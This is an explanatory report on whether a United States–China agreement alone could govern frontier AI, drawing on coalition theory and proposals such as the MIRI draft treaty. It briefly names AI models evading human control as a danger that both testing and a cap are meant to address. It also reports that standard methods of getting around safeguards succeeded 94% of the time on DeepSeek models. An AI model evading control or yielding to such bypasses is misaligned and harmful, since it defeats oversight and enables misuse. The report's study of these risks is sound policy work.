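# Whether a United States–China deal alone could govern frontier AI

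## The states and supply chains behind frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or operating a computer. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, so several proposals for controlling the technology start from a deal between those two governments. Supporters of this approach disagree about who else would have to sign. Some other states supply equipment that every maker of advanced chips needs, and some might build frontier models themselves if the United States and China held back.

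### What it takes to build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call these strengths weights, or parameters. An algorithm, not an engineer, sets their values during training by feeding the network examples and adjusting the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. The trained weights hold what the model has learned.

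Most of the computing goes into pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the result with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, which takes less computing but a lot of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

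"Compute" usually means the computing power, mostly specialised AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. People who think about governing AI care about compute because it is physical. A government can count chips or stop them at a border, and a big data centre draws enough electricity to be noticed. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, put the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State needs at peak demand.

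Running a finished model also takes compute, and the amount per answer has grown since developers found that models do better on hard problems when they first work through long intermediate steps. In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). A country could therefore have an excellent model and still be unable to run many copies of it.

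The other big inputs, researchers and the algorithms they devise, are much harder to count. The American developer Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure, covered in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), matters for regulation because the company had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed a California AI law. Co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold at that level could miss strong models. Since June the company has recommended a threshold ten times lower. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its numbers may not apply to other developers. If they do, or if its methods spread, more states have enough chips to reach the frontier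 than a count of giant data centres would suggest.

### What published weights change

A developer can keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. A model with published weights is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. In AI, "open source" mostly means open-weight, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, in November 2026.

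A government can get a closed model withdrawn, but not one whose weights have been published. In June 2026, a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). No government could do the same to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because nobody can recall published weights. Users can also remove safeguards from such a model more easily than from a closed one, and run it where no company monitors their requests.

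How much this matters depends on how good the open models are, and they are close behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index and found that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the best closed model publicly available 93 days earlier. For cyber capabilities, which worry security officials more than most, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer delay, with a different Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, in the lead. Both comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so open models are probably further behind the true frontier. Still, if these gaps hold, by next summer anyone will be able to download a model as capable as those that leading companies sell under supervision this winter.

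Keeping weights secret slows the spread of a capability but doesn't fully stop it, because a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers without having its weights. This technique is called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation can help a follower catch up cheaply, but it cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

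### Two leading powers and the states that supply them

The United States and China are known as the two AI powers because their companies make nearly all the leading models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) starts from this premise, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the companies. In the United States, the companies competing at the frontier are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The gap between the two countries' best models is a matter of months. Using the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, South Korea's science ministry counted 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

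If the two governments signed a deal, Washington would have to hold a few very powerful companies to it, while Beijing would have to hold many less powerful ones. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes the trade-off. A state can monitor a handful of firms more easily, but those firms are better able to resist or capture their regulator. When power is spread across many firms, the state sees less of what they do, but each is less able to resist once the state decides to act. The group of Chinese developers also changes quickly. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field only in June 2026, with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month, the model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

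Japan, South Korea and the countries of Europe belong to a group behind the two leaders that policy writers call the middle powers. They make models, for example at the French developer Mistral and in several competing consortia funded by South Korea, but they lack money on the American scale. Five US technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, while the European Union's current programme for large AI computing centres offers up to 10 billion euros of public funding. Brookings concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China in everything AI requires.

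Some of these states are nevertheless hard to do without. Companies in Europe, Japan and South Korea supply materials, memory chips and production equipment on which the American AI industry depends. The clearest case is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. That makes the Netherlands a chokepoint state, meaning a state whose firms supply a step in AI chip production that others cannot soon replace. A chokepoint lasts only until someone else learns to do the same step. Meituan's model is a reason to watch how long that takes, although training on Chinese chips does not show that they are as good or as plentiful as the ones a company would rather buy.

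These allies also depend on the United States. A planned computing cluster for Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, will use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so the project is exposed to decisions in Washington. The United States also uses its foreign direct product rule, an export rule that covers goods made abroad with American technology or tools, to claim authority over some equipment its allies make. People therefore disagree about whether a chokepoint state would need to be a party to a deal or whether Washington could in effect secure its cooperation.

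States outside a deal between Washington and Beijing would include the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, and South Korea, which makes memory chips and has its own AI models. They would also include countries that have no such hardware or models and can only download what others publish. Some of these states could upset the deal in different ways, while others could not upset it.

### What a deal might be for

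Which states a deal needs depends on its aim. The least demanding aim is for each side to know more about what the other is doing. Sheehan argues for this, calling it "AI safety in parallel". He proposes that American and Chinese officials and scientists share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen or evading human control. Each country would then, out of self-interest, act on what it learned. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and grants that the approach may not be enough.

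A more specific aim is to prevent a nuclear or military accident. An AI system connected to early warning or command might misread an event, or automated forces on both sides might escalate faster than officers could intervene. The remedy would be promises about how armed forces use AI, for example that a human always decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Because such promises concern military conduct, they can be worth having even if the number of frontier models keeps growing.

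Keeping dangerous models away from non-state groups, such as criminals or terrorists, is a different task. The evidence of danger is fairly good for cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The evidence is weaker for biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice build such a weapon, but experts find it hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so a single developer in any country can defeat the purpose of a deal with this aim by publishing a dangerous model, even if all the others hold back.

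The most ambitious aim is to cap the capabilities of new models or halt frontier development altogether. Proponents usually cite the possibility of losing control of AI systems, especially once those systems do much of the work of building their successors. Some recent suggestions for a cap come from AI companies. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, and cross each limit only when they reach a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their systems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but pointed out that the measure leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing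 other figures as well, including how a company divides its compute.

Governments could make limits like these binding. A cap would then have to hold against everyone able to exceed it, and that group grows as training gets cheaper. If the leaders halted completely, a developer one year behind could also catch up by repeating what they had already done, provided it could get the chips and the people.

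### Two questions inside one

A two-party arrangement is any AI commitment, from a spoken understanding to a treaty, whose only members are the United States and China. Whether such an arrangement could govern frontier AI involves two questions that people often confuse: whether both countries are necessary, and whether the two alone are sufficient.

A member is necessary if the deal cannot achieve its aim without that member. A group of members is sufficient if it can achieve the aim whatever outsiders do. If a vault has three locks and three people each hold the key to a different one, any two of them are necessary but not sufficient to open it.

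A cap on training would clearly need both the United States and China. If China stayed out, American companies would stop at the limit while Chinese companies went past it, and the same holds with the countries reversed. This leaves open what would happen if both joined and a third state bought enough chips to train past the limit. The two countries' lead over all others, however large, is good evidence that a deal needs them both. It is evidence that a deal needs nobody else only if the countries behind them could not catch up during the life of the deal, or if the two leaders could stop them.

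## When a coalition of two is enough

Whether the United States and China could govern frontier AI alone is a version of the older economic problem of why groups often fail to produce something that all their members want. That thing is often a public good, which means that nobody can keep others from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A lighthouse is the usual example. A shipowner who refuses to pay for it still sees the light, so every owner has a reason to let the others pay.

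### Groups small enough to help themselves

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of why an actor that is large relative to the whole group has more reason than a small one to provide a common good, and to organise others to provide it. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) drew on this account to explain cooperation between states. A shipowner, for example, gains from building a lighthouse alone if the lighthouse is worth more to that owner than it costs. If it costs 10 and is worth 60 to all the shipowners together, an owner with a quarter of the benefit receives 15 and will build it even if nobody else contributes. If 60 owners share the benefit equally, each receives 1, and no one builds it.

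Often no single member would carry the whole burden, but a few together would. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, imagined identical people who each choose whether to accept a restraint. Each does better by refusing, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone accepts than if everyone refuses. He called the smallest number who gain by accepting, even if nobody else does, k. Those who stay out gain still more, and the members may resent them, but the members are better off than with no agreement. If k equals the size of the group, only a universal agreement is worth signing.

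The size of k depends on how much outsiders can harm the members. Once enough shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, free riders do them no harm. Whaling is different, because if enough ships hunt without limit, the rest gain nothing from holding back, however many they are. Schelling also gave the example of a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it, where each owner who joins an agreement operates only a third of the time. With 100 owners, the agreement works if 90 join, because the members put out 30 vessels at a time and the ten outsiders bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, the number of members needed rises from 90 to 120, because 40 vessels are out at a time even when everyone joins.

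A cap on frontier AI is more like the harbour than the lighthouse, because its effect depends on how much capacity stays outside it, and that can grow even if the membership stays the same. States also differ in size, while the people in the model are identical. The model can allow for this up to a point by counting someone as two people if they affect others twice as much and are twice as exposed to them. Counted this way, two very large states could reach k by themselves.

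Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, used k to dispute the idea that cooperation among states depends on one dominant power, or hegemon. He pointed out that this idea assumes several states cannot act together. If a few large states form a group of size k, they can take over as the hegemon declines. His models showed that the result can be better overall, and better distributed, than when the hegemon was at its strongest. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, supported his conclusion but thought his argument for it was ill-founded, so they built a different model. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that critics of the hegemonic theory, including those who relied on small groups, had overstated their case. The debate gives good reason to think that a few large states can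 sometimes cooperate without a single leader, but it does not settle whether two are enough for any particular purpose.

### Groups that can secure an outcome

A group can gain from cooperating and still fail to achieve its aim. Whalers who limit their catch may earn more than they would without limits, even if the whales still die out later. Cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can do by agreement, has a stricter standard. A coalition is sufficient in this strict sense, or "effective" for an outcome, if it can secure that outcome whatever outsiders do. A member is necessary if it belongs to every effective coalition, and game theorists call such a member a veto player.

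The veto players together form the core, the members that every effective coalition must include. (Game theorists also use "core" for the ways of dividing a gain that no subgroup can improve on.) The core may be too small to be effective on its own. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution, but the five need four more votes to pass one. An effective coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it ineffective. An aim can have several minimal effective coalitions of different sizes.

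"Whatever outsiders do" is a demanding standard, because it includes things that outsiders could do but never would, such as handing all their chips to a rival. Assuming that outsiders will pursue their own interests is more realistic, but the answer then depends on guesses about those interests, which the deal may change. For example, a state that sees no point in trying to catch up with two leaders may reconsider once both stop advancing.

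Outsiders might also follow the members' example. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, studied risks that depend on everybody's precautions, and defined the minimum critical coalition as the smallest group that, by taking precautions, leads everyone else to take them too. Such a group does not have to control outsiders. This is unlikely with a cap on AI unless joining brings some reward or staying out brings some penalty. As Schelling noted of whaling, the more the others hold back, the more a ship outside the agreement can catch.

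Once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that refused, and most states joined (Anomaly 2009, reviewing Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*). Anomaly adds that the chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes, so joining cost countries much less than giving up fossil fuels would have.

### Why one defector can undo restraint

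*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes public goods for which the smallest contribution, rather than the total, sets the amount everyone gets. If landowners on a low island each maintain a stretch of dike, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so any one of them can leave the whole island unprotected. But a landowner who neglects his stretch also floods his own fields, which gives him a reason to maintain it. When Harrison and Hirshleifer compared different rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, they found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule.

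An agreement not to build something lacks that safeguard. One capable defector can undo it, and gains by doing so. Barrett's book classifies such agreements as "mutual restraint", along with bans on nuclear testing and the non-use of nuclear weapons. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduced his classification and applied it to superhuman AI. Countries can hold back without sharing costs, but they have trouble enforcing the promise, and one country that stopped training could not make the others stop. The technical work of making AI safe is instead a "single best effort" problem, like deflecting an asteroid, because one country that solved it could supply the solution to everyone.

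Shared fear of disaster does not remove the difficulty. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses simple game theory to identify circumstances in which rational players cause a catastrophe that they would all be better off avoiding.

Restraint in AI also has something in common with a price-fixing cartel, whose members cut output to raise the price. A firm outside the cartel can expand and sell at the higher price, taking sales from the members, so cartels tend to need every producer that could expand. A producer that knows it is indispensable can hold out for a large share of the gains. Unlike a shipowner who won't pay for the lighthouse, who takes nothing from those who do, a follower that catches up while two leading states pause reduces their lead and perhaps their security.

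A coalition of two is conceivable only because most states could not train a frontier model if they tried. It would be hopeless if every state were a possible defector. Those states are like Monaco and Montenegro in climate policy, which Anomaly observes emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate much, whatever they do.

### Four conditions

A minimal effective coalition has to meet four conditions, each of which applies to a stated aim over a stated period:

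1. Coverage: the members control everyone who can already defeat the aim. For a cap on training, that means every developer now able to exceed it, including any that could do so by pooling their chips.
2. Control of new supply: outsiders cannot acquire the means to defeat the aim while the deal lasts, whether by buying chips, hiring researchers or copying published weights.
3. Stability among members: each member does better by keeping the deal than by breaking it, given what the others can detect and how they would respond.
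4. Minimality: if any one member leaves, the rest can no longer achieve the aim.

A group that has coverage and control of new supply is effective in the game theorist's sense if its members keep their agreement. Coalition theory assumes that members can bind themselves to do so. No court can hold the United States or China to a promise, so stability has to be a separate condition. Stability depends largely on whether each side values future cooperation more than the quick gain from cheating.

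The minimality condition is included because people easily mistake a powerful or welcome member for a necessary one, not because it helps a deal work. If a deal would achieve its aim without a certain state, that state's agreement is not necessary, though there may still be good reasons to invite it.

### An invented example

This example uses five imaginary states and invented figures. A and B are large developers with 500,000 and 300,000 AI chips. C and D are small developers with 20,000 chips each. S has no developers and could not set any up within three years, but it makes 40,000 chips a year and can sell them to anyone. Training a frontier model takes 100,000 chips. Nobody publishes model weights, and A and B cannot control what S exports.

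Suppose the aim is a six-month halt to training frontier models. Any coalition missing either A or B fails, because the state left out has enough chips to go ahead by itself. A and B together are enough, because even if C and D pooled their chips and bought everything S made, they would have only 60,000 after six months.

Now suppose the halt has to last three years. C and D could together have 100,000 chips after a year and a half and 160,000 by the end. A and B still have coverage, because nobody else can train a frontier model on the day they sign, but they lack control of new supply. The table covers every coalition that includes both A and B, and assumes that members keep their word. Its chip figures are the most that developers outside the coalition could combine.

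| Coalition | Outside chips after six months | Outside chips after three years | Six-month halt | Three-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 60,000 | 160,000 | Works (minimal) | Fails |
| A, B, C | 40,000 | 140,000 | Works | Fails |
| A, B, D | 40,000 | 140,000 | Works | Fails |
| A, B, S | 40,000 | 40,000 | Works | Works (minimal) |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | Works | Works (minimal) |
| A, B, C, S | 20,000 | 20,000 | Works | Works |
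| A, B, D, S | 20,000 | 20,000 | Works | Works |
| All five | 0 | 0 | Works | Works |

The three-year halt has two minimal effective coalitions. A and B can bring in S, which stops C and D from getting more chips, or they can bring in both C and D, which leaves S with no customer that would break the halt. Only A and B belong to both coalitions, so they are still the core, but they are no longer enough by themselves. If A could forbid S to export, A and B would control new supply without S as a member.

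S also has to want to join. If A and B would each rather see both stop than both race, and each would soon notice a large training run by the other, they have good reason to keep the deal. But S would be giving up sales and might get little in return, so A and B would probably have to pay it. If the deal had no chance without S, S could demand a high price. Being able to sign up C and D instead limits what S can charge.

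This analysis assumes that training always requires 100,000 chips. If better algorithms halved that number every year, A and B alone could maintain the halt for about seven months instead of 18. Adding S would no longer secure three years, because the 40,000 chips that C and D already own would be enough after about 16 months. Only a coalition with all four developers would last the full three years. Needing fewer chips for training makes the chip supplier less important and the small developers more important.

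### What small numbers save, and who pays

Adding members never weakens a coalition in the table, but the table leaves out the difficulty of reaching and keeping an agreement. Two parties have one relationship to manage, five have ten, and 20 have 190. Each extra party whose consent the deal requires can also delay it or demand concessions.

Reciprocity is also clearer between two countries. If two countries agree to clean up a lake they share and one goes on polluting, the other can stop cleaning. This hurts no other country that kept the agreement, and the threat is believable because neither country wants to clean up alone. In a group of 20, members who respond to one cheat by stopping their own efforts also hurt each other, so they may prefer to leave the cheating unpunished. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the other parties went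 ahead without it.

But a small group can also save itself trouble by leaving burdens to others. Schelling cautioned that organising a disciplined choice is the members' problem, "not necessarily ours", since the members could be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or conspirators organising a monopoly. Snidal likewise distinguished two versions of hegemonic theory: a benevolent one, in which the leader provides a good that benefits others, and a coercive one, in which it makes them contribute. Two states that capped frontier AI could do some of both. They might reduce a danger to everyone while keeping for themselves the best existing models and the power to decide when to lift the cap. A country that had hoped to build such models, or to use them in its hospitals, would bear part of the burden without having a vote on the cap.

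Whether outsiders accept that burden depends partly on whether they see the cap as a public good. Anomaly criticised *Why Cooperate?* for stretching the term to cover outcomes that some people want and others oppose, such as a ban on therapeutic cloning. Almost everyone would want to avoid a catastrophe, but a government that thinks one unlikely may see the cap as a way for the two leading countries to protect their position. That government would then have a new reason to buy chips and hire researchers, so the deal itself would make it harder for the two members to control new supply.

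## Proposals for a deal led by the United States and China

Most people who want the United States and China to lead on governing AI do not claim that the two governments could do it alone. They disagree more about what the two should do together. Some want to halt frontier development for decades, while others want regular meetings where experts discuss how they test models. More restrictive proposals need more cooperation from other states.

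### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed plan by far is the complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. The draft comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that such AI could kill everyone.

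An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision of the technical body that does the daily work. The Council could add members, which might include other states with significant power or leverage over AI. The proposal keeps the Council small because the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve a change.

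A two-member council that acts by consensus can act quickly only when both members want the same thing. Challenge inspections, which a member can request when it suspects another of cheating, need the Council's consent, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own data centres. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country run its own verification programme and see everything the technical body learns.

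The central rules limit how much computing a developer may use to train a model. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must give the technical body access to its code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² operations need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models, including open-weight ones. The technical body could make exceptions for applications such as medical systems and self-driving cars.

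These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times what the draft allows. The threshold that Anthropic once called a starting point for regulation, 10²⁶ operations, is a hundred times the draft's maximum. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones on anything like the present scale.

The proposed deal would enforce its limits by tracking chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared set could therefore exceed the lower limit, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.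 Sets this small would be hard to find. The authors think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Limits on computing would not work for long if algorithms kept improving, so the draft restricts research too. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and 16 H100s could train it in nine days. Members would have to stop research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. The research ban may be the hardest part to enforce abroad, because a better algorithm from one country outside the agreement could reduce the number of chips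 that every other outsider needs.

### What other states would have to accept

The proposed agreement is meant to include as many countries as possible, but governments that joined would give up a lot of control. If France joined, a French developer planning a medium-sized training run would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Every member would have to register its larger groups of chips within 120 days and open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection. The United States and China, the Council's two members, could amend the agreement without anybody else's consent. Other countries in the agreement could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

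Chipmaking states would give up more. Inspectors would track AI chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making the chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling the machines that make AI chips would require the whole Council's agreement, even between members. While the Council had only two members, ASML would need approval from both Washington and Beijing to deliver such a machine to a factory in Japan. The rule is meant to address the risk that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

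Taiwan poses a special problem because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims Taiwan as its territory. Under the proposal, Taiwan would follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

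Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out, so those states would have trouble getting them. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, the draft would allow members to respond with sanctions at first and, as a last resort, with attacks on its data centres. A member that wanted to leave would first have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, so the right to leave would give it little protection against an unwelcome amendment.

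In return, members could go on using AI chips under supervision, and the Council's members would fund its regular budget. In a later post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI suggested that the coalition also give newcomers access to its computing clusters and that wealthier members help poorer ones with the costs. A government that feared extinction as much as MIRI does might think this a fair exchange, but a less worried government would see two foreign powers deciding which models its companies could train.

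### Two essential members in a worldwide halt

Scher and colleagues say that no AI agreement is viable unless both the United States and China belong to it, but that a deal between the two is not enough. A halt "must extend to all countries", they write, and a two-party deal without global enforcement would fail when the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. They believe that a coalition led by the two countries, and seriously worried about superintelligence, could bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work.

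The claim is that a coalition started by the United States and China would grow to include other countries. The two would resemble Heal and Kunreuther's minimum critical coalition, except that they could also use force. The evidence is thin, consisting of the two countries' influence, their lead in AI, and a prediction that other governments will sign once they understand the danger.

One of their main precedents is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. They acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and that North Korea did so after leaving. A treaty against nuclear weapons can still be useful after four such failures, but they consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so their agreement would have to work better than its precedent.

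MIRI replies that partial membership could still be enough if the members controlled the chips. It argues that outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and that outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art replacements if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies. This answer is reasonable, but it describes a coalition of more than two countries. In the same post, MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players alongside the two powers, and says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

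The post also concedes that better algorithms could in the extreme case cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take many years in a country with little computing power. Anthropic's disclosure of how few operations its 2026 models needed is some reason to worry it would happen sooner, though Anthropic had far more computing power for experiments than such a country would have.

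Governments are unlikely to accept all this at once, according to the paper, and an appendix describes one possible path in six stages, presented as hypothetical rather than as a recommendation. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids. The two countries would then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before large training runs, while other countries started to make voluntary disclosures. In the third stage, the two would lead negotiations on the limits and try out ways of checking them, and the full agreement would begin in the fourth. The last two stages cover solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and eventually building it. Under this plan, the process would start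 with an arrangement between two countries, but others would have to join before the halt began.

### Arms control and the "AI deal"

The case for starting with two countries is older than the MIRI draft. Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. In their view, this gave the two countries a "narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines against the most dangerous advances and uses. They urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss the subject privately in November 2023 and to set up an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists.

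Kissinger and Allison drew their lessons from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both stood to lose if more states acquired nuclear weapons, so they brought about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is a good argument for starting with two countries, but it also suggests that two are not enough, because the superpowers needed other states to make promises as well. Kissinger and Allison noted that even Britain and France, close allies under American nuclear protection, had built their own weapons. They thought AI would also require a global order in the long run. Formal negotiations would start among the countries with advanced AI programmes and lead to an agency like the IAEA.

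They would probably have rejected the MIRI draft. They thought some ideas repeated the failures of the nuclear era, including a six-month pause in AI development and the abolition of AI, which they attributed to MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Leading states would have to give up some sovereignty, they wrote, and no great power had ever forgone a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. They also thought AI was harder to control than missiles, because its main advances happen in people's minds, where inspectors cannot count them.

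Scher and colleagues deal with the counting problem by concentrating on chips. They answer the political objection less convincingly, by arguing that leaders would act if they understood the risk of extinction. Kissinger and Allison's history suggests that the two governments would need to be very frightened before they signed a deal, though it does not disprove Scher and colleagues' argument, since no earlier technology threatened its own inventors in quite this way.

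By 2025 China had nearly caught up with the United States in AI, and some Americans saw this as a reason to bargain. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argued that American export controls could delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it. They proposed an "AI deal" in which the two countries would keep competing but agree on guardrails and check each other's commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They hoped that Donald Trump's liking for bilateral deals would help. They argued that preventing misuse is more feasible if the two countries work together, but did not claim that a deal would control everyone. They warned that others can copy the two countries' systems more easily as the frontier advances.

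*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) makes the more unusual proposal that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI lab. They could support such a lab on their own, but that would not by itself stop a third government from supporting another.

The argument that the window for a deal is narrow also persists. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* puts the number of frontier labs across both countries at about two dozen and warns that cooperation will become harder as commercial networks expand. If the small number of labs is the reason to start with two countries, that reason weakens whenever a lab in a third country reaches the frontier.

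Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* argues that a narrow deal would probably not be enough even for the two countries themselves. It says security will require detailed coordination between countries with deep economic, cultural and scientific ties, which would show each side more of what the other was doing than formal inspections could. Two hostile governments that signed a treaty would not have those ties.

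### Talks without limits

Several proposals from 2026 would not limit AI development. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the two countries share methods for testing models and building safeguards around them. They do not ask for a treaty or a slowdown. For example, experts could discuss how to organise red teams, which attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses. They could also discuss how to study in the laboratory whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds, using harmless experiments as substitutes. Each side would keep secret which attacks work and anything about a model's inner workings.

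Knight and Singer argue for involving China partly because people can easily misuse Chinese models. In US government research, standard methods of getting around safeguards succeeded 94% of the time on DeepSeek's models and 8% of the time on comparable American ones. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, Americans have an interest in how Chinese companies build them. They would have the same interest in a capable open-weight model from South Korea or France. Knight and Singer give other countries a smaller part, suggesting for instance that Britain use its AI Security Institute to talk to both powers.

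The essay's most encouraging precedent comes from gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui caused an international outcry by announcing that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and created a national ethics committee. The case is good evidence that China will sometimes change its rules when foreigners object, but weaker evidence for a two-party deal, because the pressure came from scientists and international bodies as well as American senators.

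Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" has similar aims. He expects each country to act whatever the other does, so it is hard to say that either is a necessary member. If the United States tests its own models and fixes what it finds, those models become safer even if China does nothing. Dialogue between the two countries mainly gives each side information about the other's precautions. Sheehan thinks that leaders without this information will assume the other side is taking no precautions and race harder. He does not ask them to trust each other's promises, but he believes that experts can often tell from a conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk.

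He recognises that a rival may also learn how to build a better model when discussing safety, so he suggests comparing the gain in safety with the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt Sheehan's approach and say more about what the talks should leave out. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to discuss cyberattacks, weapons and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would not trade concessions or seek a treaty or even shared norms. Nor would they discuss export controls or Chinese access to American models, and the United States would not use the talks to press China to restrict open-weight models.

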